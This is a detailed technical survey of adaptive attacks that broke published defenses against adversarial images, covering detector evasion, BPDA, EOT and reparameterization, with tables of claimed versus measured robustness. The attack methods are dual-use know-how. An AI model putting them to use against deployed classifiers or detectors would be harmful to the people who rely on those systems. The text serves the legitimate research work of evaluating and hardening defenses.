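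$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{if } i \le N,\\[2pt] \big(d(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j z_j(x) & \text{if } i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets $1.5 \times 10 = 15$ and wins, which means the image is rejected. If the score is −0.5, the extra class gets 5 and loses, so $G$ gives the same answer as the classifier. This requires the highest logit to be positive, because a negative one would reverse the comparison. An image that $G$ assigns to the target digit therefore fools the classifier and passes the detector, and the attacker can run the existing attack on $G$ as if it were an ordinary network. This succeeded against Gong's detector 100% of the time, at an average distance of 2.31, although Gong and colleagues had reported that the detector was robust to a "second-round" attack.

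### Why the joined function needs a steady scale

Adding the detector's probability of "adversarial" to the loss would have been simpler and expressed the same goal, but that loss would have been hard to minimize with gradient descent.

The attack minimizes the squared distance from the original image plus a constant $c$ times the loss, and it has to find a single value of $c$ that works throughout the search. If $c$ is too small, the distance term dominates and the image doesn't change. If $c$ is too large, the distance term has little effect and the image ends up far from the original. The best $c$ is roughly one divided by the size of the loss's gradient, so the method needs a gradient whose size stays fairly constant.

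A probability makes a poor loss for the attacker because its gradient varies too much in size. The detector turns its raw score $d$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, whose slope is 0.25 at $d = 0$ but only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at $d = 20$. For an image that the detector is very sure about, the attacker would need an enormous $c$ to make progress, and near the threshold the same $c$ would be about a hundred million times too large. Distillation caused the same vanishing gradients in the softmax, but here the attacker's own choice of loss would cause them. The raw score avoids this problem. $G$ multiplies it by the highest logit, and Carlini and Wagner note that logits usually vary by only about one order of magnitude, while probabilities vary by several.

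### Results for all ten

The table shows how each detector did. Distances are Euclidean averages, and a dash means that the study reports no such test.

| Detector | Attack that ignores it | Attack that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: 98.5% caught | MNIST: distance 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST: 98% caught | MNIST: distance 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10: 81% caught, 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: distance 0.169 → 0.227 |
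| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST, no effect on CIFAR-10 | Fails if the attack leaves the last components alone |
| Fewer components | – | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of inner layers (first stage) | MNIST: 62% caught, 37% false alarms; CIFAR-10: 56% and 40% | – |
| MMD | Misses batches of 100 (MNIST) and 10,000 (CIFAR-10) | – |
| Kernel density | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: distance 2.05 → 3.81 |
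| Dropout | MNIST: 75% caught; CIFAR-10: 95% | MNIST: distance 2.05 → 3.68; CIFAR-10: about 5 times higher, at 1.1 |
| Blur | MNIST: stops 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase in distance |

Carlini and Wagner write that six of the ten did significantly worse than believed even against the attack that took no account of them, but they don't list the six. The most likely are the network on inner layers, both PCA detectors, MMD, kernel density and dropout. The network on inner layers had caught 99% of images from simpler attacks, and dropout had caught 96% of them on MNIST with under 1% false alarms. MMD had needed only 50 to 100 images to detect the attacks that Grosse's team tried on a neural network. The extra class and the separate network also do badly on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks means rejecting 40% of ordinary images, but nobody had claimed they would work on that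 dataset.

The PCA detector for inner layers runs a series of tests, and an image must pass all of them. False alarms accumulate across the tests, and the complete detector rejected 92% of ordinary images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

These figures call for some caution because the code for seven of the ten defenses was unavailable. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those seven, and they found the detector network attached to the classifier's inner layers very hard to train. A better version of that detector might have caught more of the generic attacks, but it is less likely to have detected the adaptive attack, which also beat the detectors that trained well.

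The blur detector is the easiest to defeat, because blurring is a preprocessing step $g$ in $f(g(x))$. A 3-by-3 average is one more convolutional layer. When the attack included that layer, the average distance didn't rise.

When the attack includes the detector, Carlini and Wagner count five defenses that add no robustness, three that add a little and two that help only on simple datasets. Dropout doesn't fit these groups well, because its fivefold increase was on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only one of the ten that is "not completely broken", although a person still can't see the changes to the photographs.

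### Why MNIST is misleading

The image PCA detector works on MNIST largely because of the dataset's blank borders. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels along the border are nearly always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mostly of those border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. The detector catches typical attacks because they slightly change every pixel, including those on the border. An attacker who knows about the detector can leave the border pixels unchanged. Photographs have no such border, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

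Kernel density fails on CIFAR-10 because in 80% of cases the adversarial image looked more typical of its assigned class than the original did of its own. Feinman and colleagues, using another version of the same attack, had found that the adversarial image had lower density than the original in 92.4% of CIFAR-10 cases. Their adversarial images lay at an average Euclidean distance of 2.70 from the originals, while fooling the undefended CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 study took an average of only 0.169. The networks also differ, but the detector was probably responding to unnecessarily large changes.

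That 0.169 also matters for judging the other CIFAR-10 results. The detector on inner layers raised the distance by 34%, the largest relative gain of the three second-network detectors, but the change to the image was still invisible.

### Attacking a detector without having it

Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half to test the limited-knowledge attacker. The defender trains on one half, and the attacker trains a copy of the defense on the other. The attacker then runs the perfect-knowledge attack on the copy and tries the resulting images on the real system. This is a transfer attack in which the substitute model includes the defense.

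Between two undefended MNIST networks, 98% of such images transferred, at an average distance of 5.1. With Grosse's extra class in both networks, the rate was again 98% and the distance 5.3. Lacking the target network more than doubles the distance an attacker needs, from about 2, but the detector increases it by only another 4%. Grosse's team had also run transfer tests, with weaker attacks, and in one of them only 2.7% of JSMA images succeeded.

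Other detectors gave similar results. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, did as well as one with full access. Images computed against one dropout network fooled another 90% of the time, or 98% when they were 15% farther from the original images. Carlini and Wagner consider this a strength of dropout because an attacker who can't predict the random draws is already attacking many networks at once, so even a white-box attack is nearly as hard as a transfer attack.

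### When the obvious loss fails

Dropout is also the study's clearest warning to testers. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the same construction as before, replacing the detector's score with the measured uncertainty. Although the attack included the whole defense, the detector still caught 60% of the images. A tester who stopped there could have reported in good faith that the defense catches most adaptive attacks.

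The detector computes the uncertainty from probabilities, and the uncertainty's scale varies too much for any single $c$ to work, so they dropped it from the loss. Instead, they drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and minimized the average loss over all of them. If every version gives the target label, the answers agree and the uncertainty is low. The success rate rose to 98%. EOT averages over random draws in the same way.

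So a tester has to put the defense into the loss and then check whether gradient descent can make progress on that loss. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, identified another way the search can fail, which they call perturbation waste. The usual joint loss is the classifier's loss plus $\lambda$ times the detector's. Under a fixed perturbation budget, the search can use most of the budget to push the suspicion score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. The right $\lambda$ may also change during the search, in which case no single value works.

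Their remedy is to work on one condition at a time. In the selective version, each step follows the classifier's gradient until the image has the target label, then the detector's gradient, switching back if the label is lost. The orthogonal version also removes from each step the part that would affect the other condition. The joined function $G$ already separates the two conditions to some extent, since the extra class stops being the highest-scoring alternative to the target label once the detector accepts the image. They attacked four detectors published between 2019 and 2021, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01, at a 5% false-alarm rate. They ran both versions on three of the detectors, but only the orthogonal one on the steganalysis detector, which processes only one image per second.

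| Detector | Attack success as first reported | Attack success in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8% |

The steganalysis result comes from a rebuilt detector that uses a small neural network in place of the original classifier. Against Dense Layer Analysis, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack only 37.4%, so even with a purpose-built method, a tester who ran only the orthogonal attack could have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

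Researchers who propose detectors now often run such attacks themselves. *GeoDetect* (2026) uses the selective method, and *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) weights the terms of its joint loss because the larger one may otherwise dominate the gradients.

Training the detector on adaptive attacks has given more hopeful results. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues found that an attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced their plain detector's accuracy to near chance, while a version trained against such attacks stayed above 70%. Carlini and Wagner attacked only the plain version.

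In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used the same idea, with a second classifier that checks the first one's answers. When they attacked four standard detectors through the detectors' own scores, 97% to 100% of the adversarial images got past. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 got past their verifier 51% to 57% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from the adaptive training. Without it, 99.8% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier.

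A Euclidean attack with a budget of 3 still got past the verifier 96% of the time on CIFAR-10. That budget is large, because changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of only 1.74. The verifier also wasn't trained on Euclidean attacks, and the experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the attack's success.

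## Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defenses with iterative attacks such as PGD, and several defenses appeared to withstand them. Carlini and Wagner, this time with Anish Athalye, tried to break the defenses in nine papers accepted by that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Seven of the nine owed their apparent robustness to gradients that an attacker couldn't use. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

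"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined the conference papers that claimed robustness to a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. This excluded two defenses with proofs and one whose paper claimed robustness only to attackers without access to the model. The study also included a detector that its paper had not presented as a defense.

Each white-box attack kept its changes to the image within a limit that the defense's own paper had considered. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, the attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error. Only four of the nine papers had complete source code available, so the team worked from its own versions of the defenses. One of these later turned out to contain a mistake.

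### Claimed and measured accuracy

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 is about 8/255. Some of the papers also combined their defense with adversarial training, but the table shows each defense alone.

| Defense | What it does | Test | Reported by its inventors | Measured in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
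| Input transformations | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | ImageNet, ℓ2, 1% of the image's own norm | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects adversarial images by their distances to other images | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Adaptive attack failed at least 95.7% of the time | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Robust to one-step attacks | 0% (0.1% after a correction) |
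| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST, ℓ2 distance of about 4 | 96% | 55% (3% in later work) |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | Claim upheld | 47% |
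| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on examples computed on an earlier network | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

The reported accuracies come from very different tests. Random resizing kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its inventors tried, which took some account of the defense. Input transformations kept over 60% against attackers who did not know there was a defense.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

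Gradient masking can arise by accident. A network may learn during training to have gradients that point the wrong way, for example. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the design of the defense makes masking inevitable. They found three causes:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are incorrect. This happens when a defense contains a step that nobody can differentiate, such as rounding, or when the computation is numerically unstable.
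- Stochastic gradients depend on random draws at test time. A gradient computed for one draw may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which the chain rule multiplies so many factors that the product becomes uselessly small or large.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of the field, adopted the same vocabulary.

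Some defenses were non-differentiable by design. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* that median filtering is probably a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through it. They concluded that a strong transformation should be non-differentiable and randomized. But an attacker often needs only an approximate gradient, so these properties may not stop an attack.

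### Running the defense forwards and a stand-in backwards

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is the remedy for shattered gradients. The end-to-end gradient of a defended classifier $f(g(x))$ is the product of the classifier's gradient and the defense's Jacobian $J_g$. If $J_g$ is zero or doesn't exist, the attacker picks a differentiable function $s$ that behaves roughly like $g$ and uses its Jacobian instead:

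$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) \;\approx\; J_s(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u), y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

The real defense still computes $u = g(x)$, and the stand-in appears only in the derivative. A stand-in can replace a layer inside the network in the same way, not just a step in front of it.

A defense that cleans images should change an ordinary image very little, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest stand-in for $g$ is the identity function. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula. The attacker runs the defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the original image. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a software toolbox in which this takes one line of code.

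Suppose a classifier receives a single number $u$ and answers correctly when the margin $m(u) = u - 0.52$ is positive. The defense rounds the input to one decimal, so 0.58 becomes 0.6. A tiny change to the input doesn't change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the input. If the attacker replaces rounding with the identity in the backward pass, the margin's gradient is 1, and the attacker lowers the input in steps of 0.02.

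| Steps taken | Input | After rounding | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.02 |

The first step achieves nothing visible, but the second crosses the point where rounding switches from 0.6 to 0.5, and the answer is wrong.

If the attacker also used the stand-in on the forward pass, they would be attacking a system without rounding, whose margin at 0.54 is still 0.02. An attacker looking for the smallest change would miss that the attack already succeeds at 0.54 and continue to just below 0.52, twice as far as necessary.

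If the classifier's threshold were 0.48 instead of 0.52, this attacker would fail. At 0.46, the margin without rounding is −0.02, so the attack would appear to have worked. But the real system rounds 0.46 to 0.5 and still classifies the input correctly. An attacker who keeps the real defense on the forward pass would notice this and take one more step, to 0.44, which rounds to 0.4 and is misclassified.

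Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the defense on both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, and many times less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing it on the backward pass alone.

When BPDA uses the identity as the stand-in, it ignores the defense's Jacobian, as an oblivious attack does. But it evaluates the classifier's gradient at the image the classifier receives, so each step accounts for how the defense changed the previous step. This helps only if the defense changes images little. In the earlier two-coordinate example, BPDA with the identity would follow the same direction as the oblivious attack and fail in the same way.

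Because each step is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Carlini himself later warned against treating it as a "magic black-box", since it often makes attacks worse unless applied very carefully. It also proved too weak against some later defenses that clean images with diffusion models.

### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) wanted to make networks less linear, since linearity was a leading explanation for adversarial examples. Their defense replaces each pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 with a row of $l$ digits. The $k$-th digit is 1 if $x > k/l$ and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit is constant except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero almost everywhere.

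Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary PGD couldn't work on such inputs, so they built an iterative attack on the digits. It reduced the accuracy of a network with the encoding alone to 50%. They also used the attack for adversarial training, and reported that combining this training with the encoding raised the best accuracy under known white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

In the defense's original evaluation, adversarial examples computed on a different, adversarially trained network reduced the combined defense's accuracy to 67%. That attack used less information than the white-box attack but did more damage, which should have raised doubts.

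For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit on the backward pass with

$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big).$$

For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive number up to 1 recovers the original code. (The paper prints the function for rounding down, which must be a mistake, because it would turn the whole row into zeros.) The first six unrounded numbers rise and fall with the pixel value, so the attacker has a gradient to follow. The gradient is crude, since a small change to 0.66 can't flip the first five digits.

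Accuracy with the encoding alone fell to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Accuracy with both the encoding and adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without any encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training against a comparatively weak attack, which didn't prepare the network for a stronger one.

### A detector that failed against an oblivious attack

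Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how densely other images surround a given image at increasing distances. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest ordinary images in a small batch:

$$\text{estimated LID} \;=\; \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

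If all the neighbors are about equally far away, every ratio is close to 1, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. Ma and colleagues found larger estimates for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, and trained a detector on the estimates from every layer of a network. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the detector's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 98.94%, which is the chance that it gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random harmless one.

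Ma's team also tried an adaptive attack, which added a loss term that penalizes high LID. The attack failed every time against the full detector. Against a simplified detector that used a single layer, it failed 100% of the time on MNIST, 95.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The team concluded that including LID in the attack's objective doesn't make detection harder.

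But this attack could change an image by any amount, so anything short of complete success meant that its search had got stuck. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient shows how to move relative to the image's current nearest neighbors, but those neighbors change as the image moves. The gradient is therefore a bad guide for the search, even though a program can compute it.

They left the detector out instead of repairing the adaptive attack, and computed adversarial examples that the bare classifier misclassified with high confidence. With a budget of only 0.015, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the images, almost the same share as for unmodified ones. The 5% in the table probably combines the 2% that the classifier still got right with the roughly 3% that the detector caught, although the table lists a budget of 0.031.

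In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) also tested LID with oblivious attacks at different confidence levels and with transfer attacks. They found LID ineffective against adversarial images computed on another network.

Ma's team told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended LID as a defense. The LID paper supports this, since it describes the detector as a proof of concept and leaves varying the attack's confidence to future work. But it also presents the failed adaptive attack as evidence of robustness, and the criticism seems fair on that point.

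### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is the remedy for stochastic gradients. Athalye and three others had introduced it in 2017. If a defense applies a random transformation $t$ before the classifier, the attacker maximizes the average loss over all the transformations it might draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of $k$ draws is enough to estimate it:

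$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big).$$

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed random resizing and padding as a defense. The method enlarges each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame filled with zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. It requires no retraining. Combined with an adversarially trained network, it came second among 107 teams in the 2017 competition that Liao's denoiser won.

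The defense looked very strong in the oblivious test. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced an undefended Inception-v3 network's accuracy to 0%, but the defended network still classified 96.9% of the same images correctly, barely below its 97.3% on unmodified images. A one-step attack with a change of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale lowered the defended network's accuracy to 52.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks fit their changes too closely to the network they attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack also looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the image is only just misclassified, and shifting it by a few pixels can easily reverse the error.

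They tested the defense against two attacks designed with knowledge of it. One used a single fixed pattern, and the other used a small fixed set of patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They wrote that considering all the patterns would be the strongest attack, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible" and said it might not even converge.

An attacker doesn't have to consider all the patterns at once. EOT draws new ones at every step, so the changes to the image can't overfit to a fixed set, which Athalye and colleagues think happened in the test that left accuracy at 32.8%. Their attack produced the chosen wrong label on 100% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the defended network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

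They also object in general to treating an attack's computing time as evidence of robustness. If generating an adversarial example takes ten seconds against one defense and one second against another, the extra time doesn't make the first defense more robust.

Guo and colleagues proposed defenses that transform the input image. Their two best defenses rebuild it. Total variance minimization discards random pixels and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with the rest. Image quilting assembles a new image from a database of a million small patches of clean images, picking at random among the closest matches. Athalye and colleagues attacked both defenses using EOT for the randomness and BPDA for the steps they couldn't differentiate. Attacking cropping required only EOT, while attacking JPEG compression and the reduction of color levels required only BPDA with the identity function. The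 attacks reduced accuracy to 0% against all of these defenses.

Guo and colleagues had criticized other defenses for violating Kerckhoffs's principle, yet they assumed a "gray-box" attacker who knew the network but not the transformation. They replied to the study by saying that their defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks complete information about the quilting process. This may well be true of the patch database, which a defender could keep secret and replace after a leak, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the method itself secret.

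### A correction to the study

The 0% result for stochastic activation pruning (SAP) was based on a mistake. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) draws on game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often random. SAP switches off random neurons in each layer, mostly those with small values, and scales up the rest to compensate.

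For each layer, SAP draws $r$ neurons at random with replacement. Neuron $j$ has a probability $p_j$ of coming up in each draw, in proportion to the size of its value, and stays active if it comes up at least once. The chance of this is

$$q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^{r}.$$

The inventors recommended setting $r$ to the number of neurons in the layer. If all the neurons in a large layer had equal values, about 63% would stay active. The network's output is the average over many such random passes.

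Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and reported accuracies of 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Two years later, Dhillon, the defense's first author, and Carlini, one of its attackers, published a joint correction, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). It explains that Carlini's version of SAP had left out the averaging over passes, so he had to double $r$ to keep the clean accuracy at about 83%. If all activations are equal, doubling $r$ leaves about 86% of the neurons active, so the team had attacked a much milder defense than the published one.

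Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong label less than 50% of the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Images computed on the undefended network succeeded against SAP 70% of the time, a sign that the defense was masking its gradients. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA, with pruning on the forward pass and the ordinary network on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

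The original conclusion still held, but only because someone designed a new attack. Measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness only if the tester attacked the right system, so a mistake in rebuilding a defense can make it look weaker than it is. Dhillon and Carlini found the error because both teams had released their code.

### Defenses that run a long computation

Reparameterization is the remedy for vanishing and exploding gradients. Suppose the defense $g$ runs a long search that maps any input to a nearby "natural" image. Differentiating through every step of the search is possible in principle, but the result is useless. The attacker can instead look for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defense leaves alone:

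$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \ \text{ for all } z.$$

The defended classifier then gives $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$. The attacker searches over $z$, and the long computation disappears from the gradient.

In Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, the obvious candidate for $h$ is the generator $G$ from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify an image $x$, the defense searches for the $z$ whose generated image is closest to $x$, and passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. The generator has presumably not learned to produce adversarial noise, so this should remove the noise.

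Samangouei's team tested this by differentiating through the whole search. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with no distance limit, fooled the weakest version of the defense 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. An attack without a distance limit fails this often only when its gradient is broken, as with the LID detector.

Athalye and colleagues used the generator itself as $h$ and minimized

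$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the classifier approaches a mistake. This always succeeded in finding a generated image that was close to the original and that the classifier got wrong. The average Euclidean distance was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Adversarial examples therefore exist among the images the generator can produce, and a perfect search would hand them to the classifier unchanged.

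The real search, however, returns a slightly different image even when given one that the generator can produce exactly, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ doesn't hold and the attack fails. The team then used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time, giving the 55% figure. That figure reflects how well one attack handled errors in the defense's search, and the idea behind the defense gives no reason to expect that much robustness.

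Carlini presented the remaining 55% as an open challenge in a 2018 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues solved it in a July 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They also searched over $z$, but added random noise to the generated image and averaged the loss over 100 draws at each step, as in EOT. An image that is misclassified under such noise should still be misclassified despite the small errors in the defense's search. Accuracy fell to 3% with the settings and budget from the 2018 study, and to 5% with the inventors' own settings, which make the search shorter and more erratic.

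The budget was a Euclidean distance of about 4, almost three times the average distance needed to fool the undefended classifier, so Defense-GAN could still add some robustness despite the 3% result. The perfect-search experiment suggests that it raises the necessary distance by about half, a modest benefit for a defense with a claimed accuracy of 96%.

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, applies the same principle with a different model. It estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it, then changes the image one pixel at a time to make it more probable. Song's team dismissed an end-to-end attack because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA with the identity avoided both problems and reduced accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

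### Five warning signs

A defense can obfuscate its gradients without its inventors noticing. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms, each of which is a result that should be impossible if the attack works properly:

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. More steps should help, so the iterative search has probably got stuck.
2. An attack without access to the model beats one with full access. This happened with thermometer encoding and, after the correction, with SAP.
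3. An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time. The attacker could simply replace the image with one of another class. The inventors of Defense-GAN and the LID detector both published such results.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none. The test is to try 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

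The rounding example shows several of these symptoms. PGD that starts from 0.58 never moves, so a larger budget doesn't help and even an unlimited one fails. Random sampling quickly succeeds, because a budget of 0.04 allows inputs from 0.54 to 0.62, and the eighth of that range below 0.55 is misclassified. A lucky guess is far less likely with images, which have thousands of dimensions, so a failed random search is weak evidence of robustness.

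The symptoms can reveal a broken attack, but their absence doesn't prove an attack is strong. Athalye's team say the list may not cover every case of masking.

### Why adversarial training held up

Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defenses in the study that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. Training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize the loss on the worst changes within the budget:

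$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization. The finished network is ordinary, with no rounding, random draws or long search for an attacker to get around, so its gradients remain useful. Attacks that follow them succeed on about half of the images. The network still classified the other 47% correctly, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower that figure enough to contradict the original claim. Mądry's team had also tested for all five warning signs.

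This is consistent with the result from Uesato's team, whose gradient-free attack also did no better than PGD on such a network. Their result is good evidence that the 47% was not an artifact of one kind of attack.

Adversarial training depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training reached only 30% accuracy because its training attack was weak. Na and colleagues' cascade adversarial training computes iterative adversarial examples on one network and adds them to the training data of a second, which otherwise trains on one-step attacks that need less computation. It kept about 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where Mądry's method kept over 70%. Na's team's claim still held up, because they had tested the defense with Carlini and Wagner's attack and reported the low figure.

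By 2018, researchers had found adversarial training difficult to apply to datasets as large as ImageNet. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes also gained little robustness to changes measured in other ways, which may also help explain why Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did so badly against a Euclidean attack in 2026.

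## Thirteen defenses whose authors had tried adaptive attacks, 2020

Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack on their own defense rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team included Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry, whose adversarial training had held up in the 2018 study. They lowered the measured robustness of all thirteen recent defenses they examined, using existing techniques, and concluded that the problem was how researchers ran their tests.

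### Selection and results

The team chose papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). For variety, they took only one defense when they expected two to fail for the same reason. They report on every defense they originally picked, but the sample isn't random, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all published defenses would fail. They initially expected one of the thirteen, asymmetrical adversarial training, to survive, so they didn't pick only easy targets. Unlike in 2018, they had the inventors' code for every defense. Twelve of the thirteen groups of inventors replied and confirmed the results.

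The table shows robust accuracy unless it says otherwise. A dash means that the study quotes no comparable figure.

| Defense | What it does | Test | Reported | Measured in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Detects images whose scores change under noise | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
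| Generative classifier | Checks how well each class explains the image | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | – | Attack always succeeds |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses and rebuilds the image | MNIST, number of pixels changed | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels needed |
| Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | Trains with a different loss | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 24% under a standard attack | Under 0.5% |
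| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each predict one bit | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to disagree on the wrong classes | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% at ℓ∞ 0.1 | 1.5% at ℓ∞ 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Compares the transcript of a recording's opening with that of the whole | Speech, largest change to the signal | – | Median needed rises from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 |
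| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one robust detector per class | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, 5% false alarms | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
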